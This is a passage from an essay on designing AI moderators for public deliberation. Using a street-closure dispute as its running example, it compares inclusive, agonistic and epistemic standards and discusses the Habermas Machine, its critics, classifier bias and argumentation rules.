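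LLMs strengthen the argument in one respect. The developers described in step 2 looked for formal structure and rude words partly because software could find them. Developers can now also prompt an LLM to look for stories, so those who still leave stories out have less reason to blame the tools.

### What classifiers detect

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment concerns African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. In "he be working", for example, "be" means that he works regularly. In 2017 Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor found that language software more often misidentified tweets in this variety as another language, such as Danish. An argument detector is unlikely to find arguments in text whose language it can't recognise.

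In 2019 Maarten Sap and his colleagues showed how a similar bias gets into toxicity detection. The people who labelled training data rated tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. Part of the cause is that some words sound vulgar to outsiders but have ordinary grammatical uses in the dialect. The labellers became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect or the author's likely race, so clearer instructions can reduce the problem.

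These studies tested classifiers trained on labelled examples, and their error rates don't apply to an LLM that follows written instructions. But LLMs can be biased about dialect too. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and his colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4, on matched texts in African American English and standard American English. The models linked speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, even though the texts never mentioned race. That experiment didn't involve moderation, and the models are now old. An organiser could run a more relevant test by writing B's remark in several dialects and checking whether the moderator steps in equally often.

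Recognising stories and emotion is a separate problem, and recent results are encouraging. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Patrick Frey, Smita Bhattacharya, Gregor Wiedemann and Cornelius Puschmann (2026) compared several open-weight LLMs and applied the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and efficiency to 64,223 German comments on X about climate change. They concluded that LLMs can reliably detect Type II features such as emotion and storytelling, even though these are rare in the data and often signalled only indirectly.

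They also found a pattern that fits Young's argument. Public speakers mostly wrote civil, rational, constructive comments that appealed to the common good. Other users were more often uncivil and expressed more negative emotion, but they also joked more and engaged more with each other. A moderator that promoted civil, rational comments would therefore tend to promote public speakers, and one that removed uncivil comments might also remove some of the replies users write to each other. The study can't show why the groups differ. Public speakers may be more careful because their jobs depend on it.

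Jigsaw, a unit of Google, tried to build a wider standard into a product. Its Perspective service became known for scoring the toxicity of comments. In 2024 it added experimental scores for positive qualities, including compassion and personal story as well as reasoning, curiosity and respect. B's remark would probably score high for personal story and low for respect. Separate scores would let a platform see both her story and her insult, whereas a single toxicity score would show only the insult. The platform still has to decide how much weight to give each quality. If it adds the scores together, B's accusation could cancel out her story. If it ranks comments by personal story alone, people will soon learn to begin with an anecdote.

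### Misleading stories and hurtful words

Stories can manipulate people as well as inform them. Suppose a fourth speaker, D, describes in painful detail how a cyclist knocked down a child on a street that another town had closed to cars. The story may be true, but the accident may be the only one of its kind in ten years. Listeners who remember the child may forget to ask how many children cars had injured on that street before it closed.

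Dryzek, following the political theorist David Miller, proposed two tests. A group should exclude communication that coerces or threatens people, and communication that cannot connect the particular to the general. He added that emotions must ultimately be rationally justifiable. D's story passes the first test, but it passes the second only if it bears on closed streets in general. The moderator can find out by asking how common such accidents are. Wu (2022) reaches a similar position in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, admitting rhetoric and narrative at many stages of deliberation if they meet baseline norms.

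Young accepted that stories and rhetoric can deceive, but she said that argument can too. She observed that many academics are good at a controlled, measured style that "commands authority". A's traffic counts could mislead the town as badly as D's anecdote, so a moderator should also ask what the counts represent.

The second test could easily bring back the problem that Sanders and Young wanted to solve. If B must connect her mother's case to a general principle before it counts, she is again being judged on a skill that education teaches. The test is much fairer if the whole group helps make that connection. After B speaks, the moderator can ask whether other residents have trouble reaching the clinic, and someone with access to the clinic's records may be able to answer.

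An LLM could also do the connecting itself. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, suggests that LLMs could turn emotional or personal stories into structured arguments, because official forums tend to prefer formal reasoning. B's remark might become "The closure reduces access to health care for residents with limited mobility." Officials would find this easier to use, but it leaves out B's mother and her complaint that nobody thinks of people like her. The rewrite also leaves the forum's preference for formal reasoning in place. It would do less harm if it were optional and shown beside B's own words after she had approved it.

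Sharoff also describes a European project, iDem, that instead simplifies what institutions write. Its researchers found that 92 to 96% of the sentences they examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. If the council's notice about the street was as hard to read, B's neighbours may have missed their chance to object.

Other critics doubt that stories can serve as justification. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued in 1996 that laws need a justification in terms that every citizen can understand, and that greetings and stories can't provide one, though they are useful in everyday conversation. This is a good reason to want general arguments before the council votes, but not to demand them from B in her first message.

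A different objection is that insults also drive people out of discussions. Carstens and Friess cite evidence that incivility lowers participants' hopes for public deliberation, and that frequent exposure to it on social media can worsen stereotypes about minorities. A moderator that tolerated all angry speech would therefore fail many of the people this standard is supposed to protect. In 2004, the communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi distinguished rudeness, which can be part of a heated debate, from attacks that threaten democracy, for example by targeting someone's social group. On this view, a moderator should tolerate swearing about the council but step in when someone politely suggests that immigrants should have no say.

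"You people never think of us" falls between these cases. B attacks a group, but probably the people who support the closure, and she accuses them of neglect. A moderator who gave the less powerful person more room to be angry would usually be guessing who that was. B seems to be the one losing out, but A might be a tenant whose child has asthma, and the transcript wouldn't show it. Such guesses could also lead the moderator to treat people differently by political leaning. It is safer to apply the same rule to both, letting people accuse each other of neglect but stopping threats and attacks on what someone is.

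### What the moderator should do with B

By this standard, B has already given an argument. People often leave out steps they expect listeners to fill in, and hers are easy to fill in. The moderator should treat her remark as an unanswered objection.

The AI moderator should therefore turn to A first. It could write, "B says her mother can no longer reach the clinic. What should the closure mean for someone in her position?" A needs to acknowledge what B said because A is trying to persuade her, and a machine can't acknowledge it on A's behalf by thanking B for sharing.

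The moderator can then ask B questions that she can answer from experience, such as how her mother got to the clinic before and what happened the last time she tried. Her answers also give others information they can check. A sincere story can be mistaken, so if a bus still stops at the clinic door, someone should say so.

The moderator should also treat B's accusation as a claim. The word "never" suggests that something like this has happened before, and the moderator could ask her what she has in mind. Perhaps the council moved a bus stop last year without asking anyone. If the moderator asks her to rephrase first, the group may never hear about it. But if B threatens A, the moderator should stop her, whatever she has been through.

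The moderator's summary should quote B on the mother and the clinic and record whether A answered her. The moderator should also ask A when the trial took place and whether anyone counted the people who stopped coming.

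## The view that moderators should keep conflict open

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe defends agonism (from the Greek word for a contest), the view that democratic politics should keep conflict between opponents open and not aim at consensus. People who want moderators to ask for reasons disagree with people who want them to make room for stories about what counts as an argument. Mouffe thinks most people in both groups are mistaken to hope that opponents will reach something both can accept.

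### From enemies to adversaries

Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argued that every consensus excludes something, and that power always affects what is excluded. If the town closes the street "by consensus", B's mother still can't drive to the clinic, and B finds it harder to complain because everyone reasonable has supposedly agreed. Mouffe wants people who make a decision to take responsibility for what it rules out, rather than claim that general principles left them no choice.

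When real discussions fell short of his ideal, Habermas blamed practical obstacles, such as people's difficulty in setting aside their own interests. Mouffe thinks nobody could remove these obstacles even in principle. She borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophical argument that people can follow a rule together only if they already largely agree on how to apply it. Even a seemingly neutral rule, such as staying on topic, requires the residents to agree first on whether B's mother is part of the topic. Mouffe concludes that no procedure is purely neutral, and this must also apply to the procedures of any moderator built on her own theory.

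Mouffe does think some forms of conflict are better than others. In antagonism, people treat their opponents as enemies to destroy. In agonism, they treat them as adversaries, fighting their ideas but accepting their right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. A may think equality requires streets that are safe for every child, while B thinks it requires that everyone can reach a doctor. Mouffe calls this shared but disputed ground a "conflictual consensus", and she doesn't expect discussion to resolve the dispute. People sometimes change sides, but she compares this more to a conversion than to losing an argument. They can also compromise, as long as they see compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

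Her practical worry is that too much emphasis on consensus makes people lose interest in politics or drives them towards movements that treat outsiders as enemies. She points to the advance of extreme right-wing parties in Europe at the time, but doesn't test her explanation against others. She is also writing about whole democracies, in which parties should offer rival ideas of citizenship. A dispute about one street might have a solution that leaves nobody much worse off, so anyone who builds a small-group moderator on her theory is extending it.

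A developer can reject Mouffe's claims about power and still accept that genuine conflicts of value should be visible in deliberation and not smoothed over. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) traces this idea to Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls. The idea is enough to justify much of what an agonistic moderator would do.

### What an agonistic moderator would do

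In the street debate, the moderator would begin by sharpening the disagreement. It might write, "A would accept a harder journey for some patients in return for a safer street, and B would not. Is that right?" Either can correct this. Unlike devil's advocacy, the question describes a conflict that A and B already have.

When B complains that "you people never think of us", Mouffe's moderator would also ask who else belongs to this "us" and what they want, because Mouffe wants politics to give collective passions an outlet. B might find that she speaks for twenty families, who could then make their own demand.

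Anger alone would not be a reason for a moderator to step in. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explains that Mouffe's concern is whether people uphold their adversary's right to participate, however heated the discussion gets. The study's category of "criticism" covers only disagreement that focuses on issues and doesn't disparage anyone, which the paper acknowledges is just part of what Mouffe would allow. A moderator that permitted only this kind of disagreement would stop some speech that Mouffe would accept. Her view allows "Your plan is cruel and I'll fight it" but not "people who don't live on this street should shut up." Other cases are harder because the moderator has to judge who accepts liberty and equality, and people disagree about what those words mean.

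Suppose that after ten minutes C, who wants the street closed on Sundays, proposes a shuttle bus, and everyone quickly agrees. Before recording an agreement, the moderator would ask what each person is giving up and whether anyone is agreeing only to end the argument. People with a minority view often go along in public while disagreeing in private, as *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) points out. The study compares two ways of helping them. In one, the system writes counterarguments to make dissent seem normal. In the other, members of the minority pass their own dissent through the system. The second suits agonism better because the objection still comes from someone who holds it.

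If the group settles on the bus, the moderator would record who still objects and why, in the objectors' own words, and suggest a date for reopening the question, because dissent can otherwise become a formality. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which applies agonism to design work, warns that a push for harmony can silence important disagreements, but that merely inviting tensions into the discussion can become tokenism.

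This standard has drawbacks. If A and B disagree only because B hasn't heard about another route, sharpening their conflict wastes their time and may leave them angrier. The standard also conflicts with common measures of success. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes several studies that use chatbots to try to move people towards the midpoint of a scale on polarising topics. By that measure, a moderator that left A and B as firmly opposed as before, but more willing to respect each other's right to speak, would have achieved nothing.

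### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is designed for nearly the opposite goal. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind to write statements that as many members of a group as possible would endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after Habermas because, in their reading, he proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

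The process runs as follows:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model, the reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning statements.
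5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises that statement. The system uses the criticisms, along with the original opinions, to produce revised statements, which the members rank again.

The reward model was trained on rankings by earlier participants. It scores each statement for each member, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the member is to prefer one statement to the other. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the probability of preferring the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so a one-point lead means a probability of about 73%.

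For a small example, suppose the group is A, B and C, and the drafting model has written only three statements. "Closure" would close the street to all cars. "Exemption" would close it but let patients drive to the clinic. "Delay" would keep it open until the council knows who needs it. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closure | Exemption | Delay |
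| B | Delay | Exemption | Closure |
| C | Closure | Exemption | Delay |

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Closure beats Exemption two to one, because A and C prefer it, and beats Delay by the same margin. A statement that beats every other one wins, so Closure wins even though B ranks it last.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a larger group, Closure might beat Exemption, Exemption might beat Delay, and Delay might beat Closure. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. With three statements, this means ignoring the narrowest victory, if one is narrower than the others. The method also prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the statements.

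Now B criticises the winner because it doesn't explain how her mother would get to the clinic. The drafting model might respond with "We support closing the street, provided that everyone who needs the clinic can still reach it." All three members could rank this first. But A and B could agree on this sentence and still be in conflict, because A may think that a bus would meet the condition while B thinks her mother needs a car.

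### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants still preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants also endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. However, the mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison didn't include a round of criticism. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

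In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64 to 68% of cases. They may have preferred it because they saw it later and had put more work into it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

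The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can raise the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first of three main experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

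A comparison group showed no such change, but its members only read and rated each other's opinions. The machine's procedure therefore had more effect than reading and rating alone, but the result doesn't show how it compares with a live discussion. The AI itself may not have been essential, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

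The researchers used a model that places text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal, then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the criticism round this rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply write down the majority's view. But the weight measures a statement's position, not the reasons it contains, so a statement halfway between A and B could have a high minority weight without mentioning the clinic.

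Overall, people's own views still moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose again, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion across the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change, which is roughly what Mouffe would expect of a conflict that has become part of people's political identity.

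### What the critics object to

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine makes agreement necessary when it should be only one possible result. If a group finds its members' positions irreconcilable, he thinks the machine has failed by its own standard, whereas a real deliberation may have succeeded. He adds that the machine's designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement but called consensus "unattainable" and expected every result to remain open to challenge.

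Part of this is overstated, because the machine can write a statement that describes a disagreement, and members can endorse it as accurate. But nothing in the system favors such a statement over a vague one that members like just as much. The voting rule also always produces a winner or a tie, even if everyone dislikes every candidate statement. A town that received the winning statement without the members' endorsement ratings could easily mistake the least unpopular option for an agreement.

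Palomo Hernández also objects that participation is private. Members never question or answer each other, so when somebody's view changes, no argument between citizens can explain it. In the street debate, A would only read a statement in which software had decided how to present B's objection, and would never have to reply to B.

Privacy does reduce the pressure on B to conform, since she can write what she thinks without A watching, and an agonist should value that. But Mouffe wants opponents to recognise each other as legitimate adversaries, and it's hard to see how they could do that if they never meet. B also gives her opinion alone, with no way to discover that other families share her problem or to join with them before the machine combines everyone's views.

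His third criticism is that the machine reduces people to suppliers and raters of opinions. They write twice and evaluate twice, and software does everything in between. They can't question the procedure or choose the topic. In the experiments, the researchers used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from 175 they had written, then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. This filtering could exclude some of the conflicts Mouffe cares about most. But Palomo Hernández accepts that choosing questions isn't strictly part of the machine, and that a group could bring its own.

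He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, because it picks the statement that maximises the group's total satisfaction. That describes a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted levels of agreement. The Schulze method only compares rankings and doesn't add up satisfaction. He is on stronger ground with his broader point that both systems treat people's preferences as something to collect and combine, while deliberation is supposed to let people argue about what their preferences should be.

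Other critics share some of these concerns. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whom it includes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* supports AI that discovers agreement among statements people have written, but not AI that writes the agreement for them.

Polis, an online platform, is closer to that model. Participants vote on each other's statements, and software maps the groups that vote alike. But even discovering agreement involves choosing what to show. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* observes that Polis highlights statements with support across groups, which makes more divisive ones less visible. An agonistic version could use the same votes to highlight the statements that divide the groups most.

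People's role could also shrink further. Participants in systems like the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this as a problem and delegates the work to AI representatives. That would make matters worse for Palomo Hernández, who already thinks people do too little.

### The designers' defence

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues anticipated the charge that they overvalue agreement. They wrote that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". They acknowledged, citing Mouffe, that different views may persist after deliberation.

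The designers developed this defence in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They describe the machine's output as a proposal that people can criticise, revise or reject. Common ground could also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would help people prepare for a vote or a negotiation. Using the machine this way would answer the complaint that the result closes the discussion. But the machine as tested learned to produce statements that people endorse. Its training did not specifically reward stating disagreements, so an organiser who wants them on record would have to ask for them or train the machine to include them.

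They also argue that organisers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. In the example, a rule that judged each statement by its lowest ranking would choose Exemption, which everybody puts second, over Closure, which B puts last. This is a good answer to the fear that the majority will always win, and the greater weight given to minorities after criticism supports it.

It does much less to answer Mouffe. Exemption is a better deal for B, but it's still a compromise that the system presents as the group's view. A voting rule can also choose only among the drafts it receives, so if all sixteen hide the disagreement, any rule will select one that does. The designers acknowledge that they built in no mechanism to make the drafts diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. They also warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

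The machine's designers respond to the criticism about private participation by saying that its job is limited, and that human moderators or other software could manage a live conversation. This is convincing if a town actually holds that conversation. Residents could argue face to face, use the machine to draft a statement, and then argue about the draft. In the 2024 experiments, however, the machine's procedure was the whole deliberation, so the results can't show how well it would work as part of a larger process. The designers also recognise that people who never interact may miss out on trust and empathy, and that agreements may be harder to carry out without trust.

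The same reply only partly answers the complaint that people's role is reduced. A group can choose its own question and discuss it before and after using the machine. But while using it, members still can't see why it included one objection and dropped another, or make it restore the dropped one.

### Writing the disagreement down

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a design that would let them do both. Each draft would have to cover the main groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism and state an unresolved conflict of values in a "tension" line. In the street debate, the line might read, "We disagree about whether a safer street justifies a harder journey to the clinic."

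The system would also stop choosing drafts by endorsement alone. It would give each draft a score:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each opinion group, diversity does the same for minority groups, and erasure measures how much of the important criticism the draft leaves out. The four weights determine how much each quality counts, and they reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Zaghouani therefore wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for the weights before the discussion starts.

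The system would calculate the last three measures from text similarity, which is a weakness. "Everyone who needs the clinic can still reach it" uses many of the same words as B's objection, so it might score well while hiding that she objects. The tension line and a right to challenge the text are better safeguards. Each participant could dispute up to three clauses per round, and people whose views were underrepresented could dispute more. The system would also link each clause to the contributions behind it, and test those links by removing a contribution and generating the clause again. If removing B's remark did not change the clause about the clinic, she would have good grounds for a challenge.

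Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for testing, so we don't yet know whether people would use their challenges or whether the tension lines would be accurate. The design also counts endorsement in the score. An agonist might prefer to leave endorsement out when scoring the part of the statement that describes the conflict, because A and C shouldn't be able to outvote B on what her objection is, even if they can outvote her on whether to close the street.

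## The view that moderators should help groups reach true conclusions

By an epistemic standard, a discussion is good if it tends to produce conclusions that are correct, or at least well supported. A town could hear every story and record every objection fairly, but still close the street because of a trial that ran during the school holidays, when traffic may not have been typical. That would be a bad discussion by this standard. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, note that this view is partly common sense, since people wouldn't exchange reasons if they thought there was nothing to figure out.

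### Better than a coin toss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks why a town shouldn't settle such questions by tossing a coin. A coin toss is fair, because it gives nobody more influence than anyone else, and it costs far less than a campaign and a vote. Estlund thinks people reject it because they expect citizens' views to be at least somewhat intelligent. He requires democracy to do better than chance, but not to beat every panel of experts.

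His model is the jury trial. A jailer should respect a verdict even if it is wrong, but only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to convict guilty people. By the same logic, B has some reason to accept a closure she considers a mistake if the town's way of deciding tends to catch mistakes.

Groups can be right without any discussion. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a vote between two options, one of which is better. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better one, and the votes are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57% of the time and a majority of 101 about 84%. Estlund sees fatal obstacles to applying this result to real democracies. An AI moderator could add another by telling all 101 voters the same false thing about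 the clinic, since their errors would no longer cancel out.

Epistemic democrats therefore rely mostly on discussion. Like Young, the political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks groups benefit from members who see a problem in different ways. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that this variety can matter more than members' average ability. The argument works best when members want the same thing. If their values differ, they may stop talking before they have used what they know, and it is less clear what a correct answer would be.

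### Why a moderator should supply opposition

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain why discussion might help. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to justify ourselves and persuade others. When people defend their own views, they tend to settle for the first passable reason, because a listener will point out what is wrong with it. They judge other people's arguments more carefully, because otherwise they would be easy to mislead.

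Emmanuel Trouche and his colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they rejected it more often when their original answer was wrong. So they judged their own arguments better when they thought someone else had made them.

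Groups can benefit a great deal from this. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 75% of groups. But people can recognise the answer to that puzzle once somebody explains it, and the street debate may not have an answer of that kind.

The theory also predicts when discussion will fail. If six supporters of the closure meet without B, nobody will criticise their arguments, and they will probably collect more reasons for what they already think. A moderator should supply the missing opposition, preferably from a real opponent. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people had more original thoughts when they faced someone who truly disagreed than someone playing devil's advocate. The moderator could therefore show the six supporters B's message before inventing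 an objection.

### Ten rules for settling a dispute

Opposition helps only if people respond to it properly, and argumentation theorists have tried to define what that means. The best-known attempt is pragma-dialectics, which the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed. They treat argument as a way for two parties to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits, and divide the process into four stages:

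1. Confrontation: it becomes clear that one party doubts or rejects the other's standpoint.
2. Opening: the parties agree on who has to defend what, and on the facts and rules they both accept.
3. Argumentation: each party defends its standpoint and responds to criticism.
4. Conclusion: the parties establish whether anyone has succeeded, and who should give way.

Real discussions rarely follow this order. A and B went straight from confrontation to argumentation without first agreeing on whether the trial's figures were reliable or whether access to the clinic was part of the question. A moderator could take them back to the opening stage by asking what they both accept.

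Ten rules apply across the stages. The names and order below follow *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* (1992), and the violations are invented.

| Rule | What it requires | A violation in the street debate |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Let others state and question standpoints | A tells B that drivers have no right to an opinion |
| Burden of proof | Defend your standpoint if someone asks you to | A answers a doubt with "prove it won't work" |
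| Standpoint | Attack the position the other person actually took | A accuses B of wanting more traffic |
| Relevance | Defend a standpoint with arguments that bear on it | A praises the volunteers who ran the trial |
| Unexpressed premise | Don't invent others' assumptions or deny your own | B denies assuming that her mother needs a car, though her argument depends on it |
| Starting point | Don't present a disputed point as agreed, or go back on an agreed one | A says "we all accept that cars are the problem" |
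| Argument scheme | Use a suitable type of argument and apply it correctly | A treats one town's success as proof that every closure works |
| Validity | Make sure the conclusion follows from the premises | "A good plan would cut traffic. Traffic fell, so it's a good plan." |
| Closure | Withdraw a standpoint you failed to defend, or a doubt the other person has answered | B accepts that a bus stops at the clinic, then repeats that there is no bus |
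| Usage | Speak clearly and interpret others carefully | A promises "local access" without explaining whether it includes cars |

In this theory, a fallacy is a move that breaks a rule and so makes the dispute harder to resolve. Threats, personal attacks and appeals to pity break the freedom rule when they pressure someone to stop objecting. B's story about her mother doesn't break it, because A can still reply. B would break it by saying that only a heartless person could ask about the bus.

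Someone can break the burden-of-proof rule by calling a claim obvious or by demanding that the other person disprove it. The relevance rule excludes arguments for a different conclusion and appeals that replace argument, such as praising one's own character. All these judgments depend on context. Questioning a witness's honesty can be a reasonable response to testimony, but it's usually an evasion when the argument rests on public statistics. A moderator that flagged every personal remark as a fallacy would often be wrong.

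Following the rules isn't enough to meet an epistemic standard. If A and B both accept figures from the school holidays, they can follow all ten rules and still reach a false conclusion. The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel have objected on these grounds, arguing that a good argument should give people justified beliefs and not just settle a dispute. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst followed Karl Popper in thinking that nobody can prove a claim beyond all doubt, so people can only keep testing what they accept. A moderator could partly satisfy both sides by asking where an agreed fact came from.

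### Norms that a forum wrote for itself

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, have tried to write down how truth-seeking people should talk. After giving up on deriving a list from principles, Duncan Sabien picked about a dozen writers he considered unusually good communicators and noted what they did differently. Under the guidelines in his *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), people should separate what they observed from what they inferred, say how confident they are, and keep at least two explanations in mind. Rob Bensinger, one of those writers, set out ten norms in *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). Under one of them, people may respond to a single point without taking on the whole argument.

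Both lists overlap with pragma-dialectics. For instance, they ask people to distinguish what someone said from how they interpret it. But the pragma-dialectical rules mainly cover people's obligations to each other, so a speaker could be absurdly overconfident without breaking any of them, as long as they defended the claim when asked. The LessWrong norms also cover how people handle their own beliefs, so they treat overconfidence as a fault even if nobody objects to it.

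Bensinger also asks people not to treat arguments like soldiers sent out to win for their side. If Mercier and Sperber are right, few people can do this well alone, and it may work better to let A and B each argue one side and have the group judge. A later reviewer on the forum similarly wrote that two people who take opposite sides can be seeking the truth in a healthy way.

Sabien's method shows what admired writers do, but not that it made them right more often. He also accepts that his guidelines take effort. When people object that they would never say anything if they had to try so hard, he thinks the right response is often "correct, thank you." That response can work on a forum whose users have other places to talk, but not in a town discussion with B, who has to live with the decision. Sanders and Young would expect people like her to give up first. In *Rationalist Discourse Is Like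 Physicist Motors*, Zack M. Davis (2023) doubts that "rationalist discourse" is a distinct category. He argues that physics can explain why a motor is inefficient, but nobody speaks of physicist motors. If he is right, rules that help strangers argue on a forum won't necessarily help neighbours decide about a street.

### Two rules as instructions

A developer could turn the burden-of-proof rule and Sabien's rule about observations into prompts:

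- If someone questions a claim and the person who made it neither defends nor withdraws it, remind that person of the question. Do not demand a defence of a claim that nobody has questioned.
- If someone presents a conclusion as though they had observed it, ask what they observed. Treat figures and stories alike.

Under the first instruction, the moderator has no reason to ask B for evidence yet, because nobody has questioned whether her mother can reach the clinic. B has challenged A's proposal, so A has to reply. If A then doubts B's claim, B has to defend it. A moderator that asked B for evidence immediately would be raising a doubt itself and making her answer it.

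The second instruction covers claims that both sides let pass. The counters recorded fewer cars on this street, but A may have inferred that there were fewer cars in town. The moderator could ask whether anyone counted cars on the next street. It could also ask B whether her mother has tried to reach the clinic since the closure or expects that she couldn't. Sabien suggests a polite wording for such requests: "Would you mind saying what you actually saw?"

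Models may apply some rules more reliably than others. Korre and colleagues found that LLMs label the structure of arguments as well as people do, but struggle with tasks that need social and pragmatic understanding. The models they tested are now old, but the difference suggests that an AI moderator would detect an unanswered question more reliably than a subtle distortion of what B meant.

### When there may be no correct answer

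Suppose the town now knows that the closure would prevent about two injuries a year and add twenty minutes to the clinic journey for thirty patients. A still supports it and B still opposes it. A moderator that judged whose conclusion was sounder would have to decide how much extra travel is justified to prevent an injury, which is what A and B disagree about.

Estlund and Landemore reply that anyone who denies that political questions have right answers must also deny that a war of conquest is wrong. Epistemic democrats only need to assume that some decisions are morally worse than others. This is a good answer to people who reject moral truth altogether, but it doesn't help much with the street, because some decisions can be clearly wrong while several others remain reasonable.

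Even if the moderator has the right answer, that doesn't entitle it to decide. Estlund calls assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can reasonably doubt that someone is an expert, and he thinks political authority needs a justification that could be accepted from all reasonable points of view. B has no obvious reason to trust a language model's judgment of what her mother's time is worth.

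Many defenders of the epistemic standard would answer that a moderator can improve the process without knowing the result, just as a judge can run a fair trial without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. A moderator can ask for missing facts, for example, as in hidden profile tasks, where a group finds the right answer only if members share what each of them alone knows. In *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, Fabienne Peter (2016) gives this approach some philosophical support by arguing that epistemic value can lie in the procedure as well as its outcomes. In *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Schwartzberg (2015) proposes a "judgment democracy" that respects people's individual judgments without relying on an independent standard of correctness.

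This reply works for much, but not all, of what a moderator does. A moderator can't question every claim, and picking out the doubtful ones takes some view of what is likely to be true. So does choosing which objections to raise. If everyone accepts the traffic counts, the moderator should probably ask about the school holidays and not suggest that the council faked the data. The closure rule raises a harder problem. A moderator can ask B whether A has answered her, but if she keeps saying no, the moderator has to judge A's answer to tell whether she is being stubborn or A is being evasive.

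A moderator also cannot always stay neutral. If a resident says the clinic shut last year and the moderator knows it is open, staying silent could let the town decide on a false premise. Researchers can only test whether a process leads to the truth by trying it on questions whose answers they already know. A process that works on logic puzzles may not work as well on questions about what people owe each other.

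### When people ask an AI who is right

Millions of people already use an AI that does judge. Users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and get a public reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 such requests from spring 2025. Users wanted Grok to verify something in 17.8% of them. Another 12.5% were part of debates and included questions such as "Who is right?"

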